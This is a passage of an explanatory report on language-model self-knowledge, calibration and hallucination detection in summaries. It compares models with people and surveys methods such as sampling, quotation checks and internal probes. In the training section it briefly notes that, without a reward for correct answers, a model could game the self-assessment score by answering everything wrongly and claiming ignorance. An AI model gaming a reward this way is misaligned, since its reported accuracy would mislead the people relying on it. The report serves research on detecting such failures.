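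The exception arose because models trained to reason step by step, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it to find out. This is a sensible method, but it means that asking first saves no work.

A group of models also usually predicted a model's success better than the model itself did. When Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku for 20 judgements on each general-knowledge question, the share of "yes" answers predicted its performance with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average judgement of all the models. The group did worse in only one of seven such comparisons, by 0.002.

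The models' shared sense of difficulty was not very accurate either. On general knowledge, the correlation between the difficulty the models expected and the actual difficulty was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed or had the same result. Their shared sense of difficulty was therefore partly an ability to recognise very easy and very hard questions.

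The models' written reasoning often contained clues about their success that their final judgements did not reflect. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features such as the length of the reasoning and the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". It predicted success better than the model's own judgement on three of the six benchmarks. On legal questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.79, while a Gemini Flash model's judgements scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

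The study probably missed some of the models' self-knowledge, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a model is 55% or 95% confident. It also tested no models from the second half of 2026, such as Gemini 4 Argon. But Argon's low error rate is compatible with the findings, because a model could achieve it by judging very well which questions are hard, without knowing anything about its own particular gaps.

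### Training for self-knowledge

If a model has information about its likely errors that its stated confidence ignores, training might teach it to use that information. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried this with small open models and trivia questions. Their method works as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes.
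2. It asks each copy a question and, in a separate conversation, asks whether the copy knows the answer.
3. It gives a copy one point for a right answer and one point for correctly predicting whether it would be right.
4. It adjusts the original model towards the copies with the most points, then repeats the process.

Without the point for a right answer, only the prediction would count, and a model could get full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it didn't know.

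Park and colleagues measured sensitivity by comparing how often a model claimed to know the answers it got right (the hit rate, H) with how often it claimed to know those it got wrong (the false-alarm rate, F):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A result of 0 means no self-knowledge, about 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is nearly perfect. This d′ applies to judgements about answers, so it isn't the d′ for the task itself described earlier.

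| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Much larger commercial models without this training scored 0.95 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.94 (GPT-5.2) and 0.68 (Gemini 3 Flash). Counting correct predictions alone can mislead. Gemini 3 Flash correctly predicted whether it would be right 91% of the time, but it answered 93% of the questions correctly, so its predictions would have been accurate more often if it had always predicted it would be right. The published figures imply that it predicted it would be right on 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong.

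Better self-knowledge doesn't make a small model as reliable as a large one. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B was wrong on 54% of the questions it claimed to know, and afterwards on 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 4%, mostly because it knew far more of the answers.

The gains carried over to other sets of questions and to languages other than English. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-knowledge, describes other work in which rewarding accurate self-assessment made models express uncertainty more faithfully. It also cites evidence that long chains of reasoning can worsen self-assessment while improving answers, so self-knowledge won't necessarily improve as models become more capable.

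### Introspection or a sense of difficulty?

Researchers disagree about what this kind of training improves. It might give a model better access to its own state of knowledge, a form of introspection. Or it might only teach the model which questions tend to be hard, much as an experienced teacher can guess which exam questions a class will get wrong.

Park and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by teaching models some invented facts before the self-knowledge training, which used only real trivia. The training still made the models better at judging which questions about the invented facts they could answer. The models can't have learnt from real trivia which invented facts they would remember, so this is some evidence that they weren't just using a simple rule about difficulty. But they may have relied on familiarity, treating a name from their earlier training as a sign that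 they knew the answer, whether or not they remembered the fact.

Kadavath and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can predict its own results better than another model can. They used two models of the same size that had learnt from different text. They trained each to predict its own results on trivia questions and, separately, the other's. One model had no advantage in predicting its own results (AUROC 0.863 for both), and the other had a small one (0.872 compared with 0.846). Most of what the models learnt was therefore equally useful for predicting the other model's results.

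Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a convincing test of introspection must meet two conditions. The task must require information from the model's internal states that the model couldn't get from the prompt, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just be influenced by them. All of a model's output depends on its internal states, even when it does something nobody would call introspection, such as correctly labelling a film review as negative.

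Researchers re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to predict features of their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did about as well as the models. When the researchers changed the task so that the meaning of the text gave no clue, the models were barely more accurate than if they had always chosen the more common label.

Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude models to insert a concept, and the models sometimes reported that something had happened. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models but added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in those trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They seemed to detect that something was unusual but could not tell what had caused it.

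Singh and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that models introspect, which is a weaker claim than saying that they can't. They also set a demanding standard. They accept that even perfectly accurate reports from a model would not meet it without evidence about how the model produces them.

This dispute may not matter to someone deciding which answers to check, because a good sense of which questions are difficult is useful wherever it comes from. But if models share that sense, it can't show which of two similar models is more likely to be right about a particular question, or flag a model's errors on questions that look easy.

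## How does human self-knowledge compare?

Like models, people are overconfident, especially on hard questions. When people and chatbots have taken the same tests, the chatbots have judged their own performance about as well as people did, and sometimes better. Most of that evidence comes from models released before mid-2025, and from quizzes and predictions rather than summaries. People can become very well calibrated, but mainly in work where they soon find out whether they were right.

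### Overconfidence and difficulty

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1977), in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?*, showed people 12 children's drawings and asked whether each came from Europe or Asia. People also gave the probability that each answer was correct, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. They were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 68%. When people predicted whether share prices would rise or fall, 47% of the predictions were right and average confidence was 65%.

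Overconfidence shrank as accuracy rose, and people who got more than about 80% of the questions right were often underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

Much of the effect needs no special psychological explanation. Confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Suppose that moving from an easy quiz to a hard one lowers someone's accuracy from 90% to 55% but their confidence only from 80% to 70%. They go from 10 points underconfident to 15 points overconfident, even if they aren't trying to impress anyone. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the same effect in models, treats this as the simplest explanation.

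### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar, then asked them how they compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter did better than 12% of students on average, but thought they had done better than 62%. The best students placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that someone who can't recognise a valid argument won't notice that their own is invalid. In support of this, they found that a short lesson in logic helped weak students judge their results more accurately.

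Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (2002) replied that two ordinary facts could produce the same pattern: most people think they are above average, and people's estimates of their performance are only loosely related to their scores. Suppose the average student claims to be at the 65th percentile, and every 10 percentiles of real performance add only 2 to the claim. Students in the bottom quarter are, on average, 37.5 percentiles below the middle, so their average claim will be

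65 − 0.2 × 37.5 = 57.5.

The top quarter will claim 72.5, although their true average is 87.5. The same rule describes every student's self-knowledge, even though the weakest seem greatly overconfident and the strongest seem modest.

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores, using methods that avoid this problem. They found little sign that low scorers had worse self-knowledge. But Rachel Jansen and colleagues (2021) ran large replications and found that low scorers were somewhat worse at judging whether they had answered correctly. A weaker version of the original claim may be true, but the gap between the 12th and 62nd percentiles is poor evidence for it.

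### What feedback does

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service with what happened. When forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained close to 30% of the time, and other percentages matched about as well. Forecasters make thousands of these predictions and find out within a day or so whether it rained.

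Ordinary people can improve with similar feedback. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions in sets of 200, and after each set showed them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Most of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over only partly to other kinds of question, so a forecaster who is well calibrated about rain may still be overconfident about other subjects.

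People who summarise documents rarely get this kind of feedback. Readers who notice a newspaper's mistakes seldom report them, as Maier found, and a doctor may never learn that a discharge summary left something out. Chatbots don't usually get feedback on whether their earlier answers were right either. Training on human ratings does provide feedback, but Michael and colleagues warn that it may teach models to express too much confidence if raters prefer confident answers.

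### People and chatbots on the same tests

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people and chatbots did the same tasks and rated their confidence in each answer. In the first two, they predicted American football results and Oscar winners. In the other three, they identified sketches in a game like Pictionary and took two quizzes. In these three, they also estimated their total score after a short practice round and again at the end, without learning how they had done in the main round.

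The first quiz asked whether a figure, such as the number of baseball players who hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season, was above or below a given threshold. The second was about an unnamed university, so that nobody could look up the answers. Each quiz had 110 human participants, and each chatbot took each quiz 100 times. The table shows average scores and estimates.

| | First quiz: predicted (of 22) | Score | Estimated afterwards | Second quiz: predicted (of 30) | Score | Estimated afterwards |
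|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, then 2.0 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

People lowered their estimates after both quizzes, while Gemini raised its estimates and ChatGPT's hardly changed. The most extreme result came from the sketching game, where Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would identify 10 of the 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4. GPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did, but raised its estimate from 13.2 to 16.1, while people lowered theirs from 13.1 to 12.9.

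According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations. Trent Cash gives the example of someone who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16. But people's estimates became significantly more accurate only in the sketching game. In the first quiz, people had predicted their average score almost exactly, and lowering their estimates afterwards made the average estimate less accurate. Each question had two options, so guessing would have given about 11 right answers, more than people thought they had got.

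Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the other hand, became significantly more accurate in both quizzes. (The statistics probably make this look more certain than it is, because 100 runs of one model are not as independent as 100 people.)

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how a task feels, such as whether a name comes to mind easily, and that models have no such feelings. That could explain why ChatGPT and Gemini failed to lower their estimates, but it doesn't explain Haiku's improvement.

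Individual errors can also be large even when the average prediction is accurate. In the first quiz, people's average prediction was within half a question of their average score, but a typical person's prediction was 3.5 questions too high or too low. Judged by the size of individual errors, the models' estimates were more accurate than people's in 13 of the 24 comparisons across all five studies, equally accurate in 4, and less accurate in 7.

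On sensitivity, the models did better than people in 10 of 28 comparisons and worse in 4. In the first quiz, people's confidence didn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so weakly (0.65). But people were mostly guessing, and they can't tell which of their guesses are lucky. On the sketches, which people could often recognise, people scored 0.79 and GPT-4 scored 0.76.

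The people were also ordinary online participants who earned a cent for each right answer, so we can learn little about experts from these results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), both experts and models predicted the findings of neuroscience studies more accurately when they were more confident. The researchers inferred the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to two versions of an abstract, so the study doesn't show whether the models could have stated their confidence.

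### The hard-easy effect in models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. (Weighting every question equally in their detailed results gives about 81% and 72%, the same 9-point gap.) The average gap depends on the mix of questions, because models were overconfident on some sets and underconfident on others. The table gives averages for the 11 models on four of the sets, calculated from the published results.

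| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logic problems from a law-school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| True-or-false general knowledge | 92% | 82% |
| Multiple-choice science | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 82% | 94% |

Of these tasks, reading comprehension is the most similar to summarising, and models were underconfident at it. But how hard a task is depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic problems with average confidence of 86%, while o3, which reasons step by step, solved 97% with average confidence of 82%.

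In a fifth test, the prompt contained answers presented as the models' own. About half were deliberately wrong, so average confidence in them should have been close to 50%. It was 54% for o3 but 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, which evidently accepted nearly all of them.

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test based on US government life tables. In one question, the model must guess the age at which an American man who has reached 25 will die, and say how confident it is that the guess is within five years of the truth.

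Suppose the model guesses 78 and gives a confidence of 35%. It will be right if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83. Suppose also, to keep the numbers simple, that of every 1,000 men alive at 25, 660 reach their 73rd birthday and 370 reach their 84th. Then 290 die at those ages, so the guess has a 29% chance of being right and the model is 6 points overconfident. A different guess might have had a better chance, but the test compares the model's confidence with the chance for the guess it made, so a model can guess badly and still be well calibrated.

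Narrowing the margin to one year makes the question much harder, and widening it to 20 years makes it easier, but the models adjusted their confidence too little. With a one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The researchers set the difficulty in advance and knew the true probabilities, so the pattern didn't come from sorting questions by how many the models got wrong.

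Confidence matched accuracy much more closely in the five models marketed as reasoning models than in the other six. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the others. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points for the reasoning models and 7.3 points for the rest. For Claude 3 Haiku it rose by 10 points, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

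Some of the models may have memorised the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in about 71% of answers by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost no signs in answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's average confidence (53.1%) was still close to its accuracy (54.5%), so memorisation doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models. No people took these tests, so the comparison with human overconfidence relies on older research.

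### Models from 2026

Few studies directly compare people with 2026 models, and the largest one concerns faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,667 adults who each judged whether 20 portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. They were right 85% of the time. The researchers then gave 19 models 198 portraits from the same collection.

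Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. The most overconfident, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was also the least accurate. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger pattern and calls for the same caution, since a model that is often wrong has more room to be overconfident. Among five newer models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its 92.8% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was 5.7 points underconfident. Both were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by 8.5 and 9.3 points respectively.

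According to the paper's full title, models have not overtaken people's "calibration", which here means a balance between the two possible answers. People were about equally good at recognising real and AI-generated portraits. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-generated portrait but labelled 23% of the real photographs as AI. A model can favour one answer in this way and still state its confidence accurately.

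In Kim and colleagues' study, the models rated their confidence in every answer, while people rated theirs in a survey after the test, so the results can't show whether people or models were better at knowing which of their answers were wrong. More confident people tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.38), but someone can know that they are good at a task without knowing which answers they got wrong. People seemed readier to admit uncertainty. About 49% ticked "feeling/intuition" on a list of strategies, while the models' 3,738 written explanations contained essentially no expressions of intuition or doubt. However, the models had no such list to prompt them.

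Good calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one set of 24 questions, Gemini's confidence tracked its accuracy as well as any model's. On another set of 12, it gave 11 answers 100% confidence and the other 95%, but the automatic marker rejected four of them. At least one rejection was unfair, because Gemini had only added a middle initial to a correct name. Someone who checked only answers with confidence below 80% would have checked none of the 12.

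The two sets used different confidence scales, which may explain part of the contrast. Oliveira also tested 69 people, but none of the study's five tasks met both of its reliability standards, so the study adds little to the comparison between people and models.

### Do models lack metacognition altogether?

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and adjusting it accordingly. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely". A model chooses each word according to probabilities learnt from text, and in their view nothing inside it separates true continuations from false ones. On this view, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is producing a likely phrase, not reporting doubt. People, by contrast, can detect conflicts and errors in their thinking and withhold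 judgement. The article is theoretical and presents no new experiments.

This is too strong as a claim about what models can do. Kadavath and colleagues' models could predict which of their answers were right much better than chance, and Gemini 4 Argon chose well which AA-Omniscience questions to leave unanswered. In LifeEval, the correlation between the reasoning models' confidence and their true chance of being right averaged 0.94. Models couldn't do these things without some information about how likely they were to be right. They can also answer "I don't know", even though, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out, they must always produce some text.

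Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept all of this, because they say the problem remains even when a model's answers are accurate and well calibrated. They think the model has no process of evaluation behind its answers. But if no pattern of answers could count against that claim, we can learn little from it about whether to use a model's confidence to decide what to check.

People may not fully meet this standard either. Cash and colleagues describe research suggesting that people judge their own knowledge partly from indirect cues, such as the kind of question or how easily an answer came to mind. In classic experiments, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were shown not to be the real causes.

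Evidence that models have knowledge of their own workings is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learnt to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model used information that an outside observer lacked. In another experiment, models' stated judgements about grammar reflected their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. The book concludes that metacognition in models is detectable but limited, and that the evidence is weakest for control, meaning the use of doubt to decide what to do next. This conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that models have no metacognition, and it is compatible with Moran and Whiting's finding that a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for models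 in general.

Some apparent failures of self-knowledge may be failures to express it. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes between confidence that researchers infer from a model's workings and confidence that the model states, and treats the second as the true test. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that people's and models' stated confidence has similar faults, but that models may also have uncertainty they don't communicate.

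A model's stated confidence can depend on how the user asks for it. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes a method that asks a model for its confidence in one prompt and its answer in another. On two sets of exam-style questions, this reduced overconfidence and made the models' confidence respond to difficulty more as people's does. The models must have had some information about difficulty that the usual way of asking failed to bring out, because greater caution alone would have lowered their confidence on easy and hard questions alike.

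## Can a model tell when its own summary is wrong?

Current evidence suggests that models have only a limited ability to tell when their own summaries are wrong. When small open models summarised news articles, their stated confidence barely indicated which summaries were wrong. The best self-checking methods gave a bad summary a higher risk score than a good one about two times in three. Those models are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but most of the evidence on newer models comes from question answering or code.

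A model should find it easier to check a summary than a fact recalled from memory, such as somebody's birthday, because the source document is still in its prompt. It could in principle find any contradiction or addition by rereading. But whatever led it to misread a passage the first time may mislead it again, and it may accept an added fact because it recognises the fact as true from its training. Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,336 news summaries, inserting true descriptions of people and places into a third of them and false ones into another third. When GPT-4o sorted the summaries into the three groups, its F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing.

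One sentence from an imaginary summary of the Northfield insomnia trial illustrates each method below: "The researchers said the course could replace sleeping pills for some patients." The source attributes this claim to Helen Marsh, an outside pharmacist.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods for detecting hallucinations in the output of four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to summarise a BBC article in one sentence. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models (0.5 is no better than chance).

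| Method | News summaries | Question answering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement between samples) | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Model judges its own output true or false | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between samples) | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| PRISM (internal signals) | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Every method did worse on summaries than on questions. Some of that gap may come from wrong labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled the summaries as hallucinated or not, using the BBC's own introductory sentences as reference answers, which often contain facts missing from the article. Wrong labels would pull all the scores towards 0.5.

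### Asking for a confidence score

The simplest check is to ask the model how likely it is that the source supports each sentence of its summary, then reread only the sentences that score below a threshold such as 80%. This could miss the error in the Northfield sentence, which might well score 95% because the remark about sleeping pills is in the source and only the speaker is wrong.

A model's stated confidence seems to help mainly when the answer already sounds unsure, which is when readers need it least. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared ways of measuring uncertainty in question answering. It found that stated uncertainty was the best at catching answers in which the model was openly unsure, but the worst at catching confident errors. Signals from inside the model did better on the confident errors.

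A score for a whole sentence can also hide a wrong detail among right ones. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) used repeated sampling to score long answers that Gemini 2.5 and other models gave from memory. The best AUROC for individual claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and subject, but no method scored above 0.716 for sentences. Asking about "the researchers said it" separately from "the course could replace sleeping pills" might therefore help, though nobody seems to have shown this for summaries.

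Research on confidence in summaries is at an early stage. *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (2026) claims to be the first to define calibration for summarisation, but its definition covers the scores that evaluators give, not a summariser's confidence in its own work. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) included Claude Sonnet 5, but its check of longer answers found only five claims that the evidence contradicted, too few to show whether confidence was lower on errors. The paper also warns that a precise percentage can make users trust an answer too much, even if the model is well calibrated on average.

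### Generating several summaries

Sampling methods assume that a model's inventions vary more than its accurate statements. Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. Applied to a summary, it works as follows:

1. The model writes several more summaries of the same source, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A checker compares each sentence of the original summary with each of the new ones.
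3. It flags the sentences that the new summaries contradict most often.

Semantic entropy, which other researchers developed at about the same time, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If p is the share of samples in a group, then

H = −Σ p ln p,

adding up over all the groups. Suppose the model writes ten sentences about who made the remark on sleeping pills. If seven name the researchers and three name the pharmacist, H is 0.61, which is a warning. If all ten name the researchers, H is 0, the lowest possible value, and the error looks completely safe.

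Neither method was designed for summaries. SelfCheckGPT was first tested on biographies that GPT-3 wrote from memory, and semantic entropy on questions and mathematical problems. Two good summaries of a document can make different points, so disagreement between them needn't mean that either is wrong. This may be why semantic entropy was close to chance on the BBC articles.

SelfCheckGPT can catch many errors, but it also raises many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) tested it on outputs from RAGTruth, which includes summaries. It caught 84% of hallucinations in outputs by Llama 7B, a small, old model, but 47% of its flags were false alarms. On a different dataset, it caught only 32% of hallucinations, and a third of its flags were false alarms.

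Sampling measures how much a model's output varies, so taking more samples won't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model consistently mistakes the researchers for the speakers, raising the temperature will change the wording but not the misreading. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B answered questions about short passages ten times each, and about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten answers.

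In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The drop follows largely from the definition, since self-consistent errors leave almost no disagreement to measure, while some right answers do vary. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the other errors than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. If the same is true of summaries, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

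### Quoting the source

A model can also attach a supporting quotation to each claim. Ordinary software can then check whether the quoted words appear in the source, which exposes invented quotations. But a person or a judge model still has to decide whether the words support the claim.

For the Northfield sentence, the model might quote "the course could replace sleeping pills for some patients". The software would accept the quotation because those words are in the source, but it leaves out the speaker's name, which comes just before them. A reader who saw the full sentence would notice the mistake at once.

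A quotation can also support only half of a claim. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The cited source supports the part about hubs, but none of the retrieved sources supports the part about switches. A quotation may also concern the same subject as the claim without supporting it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, has a judge model check that any quoted words appear on the cited page, then decide whether the page supports the specific claim or only concerns the same area of law.

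Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how often genuine quotations fully support the claims they accompany. They gave 14 models sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 clinical questions, and told the models to support every claim with a short exact quotation. Software checked the quotations' wording against the guidelines. A judge model then decided whether the quotations alone supported everything in the claim. The last column adds claims for which a later search of the same sections found a better quotation.

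| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. The search found full support for 316 of the 414 claims that failed this test, so about three-quarters of the failures would be false alarms if we used the quotations to detect hallucinations. The evidence was usually available, but the model quoted too little of it. Longer claims explain only part of the gap between models.

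These were answers to questions. A summary may be harder to support with short quotations because one sentence often condenses several paragraphs. Quotations still let a reader check a summary much faster, provided they include enough of the surrounding text. But like other checks on individual claims, they don't show what the summary left out.

### Reviewing the draft

Many users ask the model to check its work. A model would find the error in the Northfield sentence if it reread the source and checked who was speaking. Whether it does so may depend on whether the text is presented as its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models identical errors, mostly in mathematics, presented either as their own work or as somebody else's. On average, the models missed about 64.5% of the errors in their own work that they could correct in somebody else's. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 41.4%.

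Starting a new conversation might therefore help, because the draft no longer appears as the model's own. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 items it had written (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted errors caught | Flags that matched no planted error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same conversation | 28.3% | 73.8% |
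| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 79.0% |
| New conversation | 27.1% | 68.5% |

Reviewing in a new conversation was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one, but not significantly better than reviewing once in the old one. The false-alarm figures are probably too high, since some flags may have identified real faults that nobody planted. Song also had to discard one set of results because most of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The reviewers had no source document to compare the text with; having one would presumably have made errors easier to find.

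Evidence suggests that self-review improves summaries a little. In the 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries by Liu and colleagues, people's lead on faithfulness shrank only slightly when the models checked and revised their drafts. Revision also depends on the accuracy of the check. *ReFeed* (2025), which trains a model to revise summaries using feedback from another model, found that mistakes in the feedback can carry over into the revision. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) repeats the revision until a detector finds no more errors or the process reaches a fixed limit, so an error that the detector can't recognise could survive every round.

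Having a different model review a summary avoids any favouritism towards the model's own work, though models don't always favour their own summaries. Min and colleagues compared models' ratings of their own summaries with other evaluators' ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other evaluators did, but Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower.

A different model may also make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. That is much less overlap than in the Colombian law test, perhaps because an open question allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice one. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, on the BBC articles, disagreement between models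 was also a better sign of a poor summary than a model's disagreement with itself. But the correlation was weak (−0.21), and the study measured quality by how many words a summary shared with a reference, which is a poor measure of faithfulness.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 pieces of work to compare pairs of reviews. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in new conversations found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Adding a second model is sensible if it is at least as capable as the first. However, models tend to find the same questions difficult,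 so both may struggle with the same passage. A second model that checks a summary is an external detector, with the error rates described earlier.

### Reading the model's internal signals

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether the output contains an error. They can also measure attention, which is roughly how much each new word draws on each earlier part of the text. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, use the share of attention that goes to the source:

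source share = attention to the source / attention to all the text so far.

A low share suggests that the words came from somewhere else. An invented price of £40 for the Northfield course might stand out, but the sentence about sleeping pills probably wouldn't, because nearly all of its words come from the source. Partly for this reason, Piya and Beheshti also check whether the source supports each sentence before revising it.

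Results differ on how well internal signals work when the model has a source. Li and colleagues tested PRISM on RAGTruth with Llama 3.1 8B and found an AUROC of 0.80. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods, most of them based on internal signals, with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance.

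The labels may explain the difference. Li and colleagues had their models write new responses, which GPT-4o-mini labelled. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the human labels that came with the dataset, which are more trustworthy. But those labels were for responses from earlier models, so Llama 3.3 was apparently reading text it hadn't written, and its hidden states may be less useful for detecting another model's errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also showed that some other benchmarks are far too easy. On one of them, a simple comparison of the wording of right and wrong answers scored 0.98 without using a model.

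Most users can't apply these methods directly to commercial models, because companies don't normally give them access to the hidden states. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, get round this by having a small open model read the summary and using that model's internal signals instead. They report reasonable results on output from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, even when the small model has only 0.5 billion parameters.

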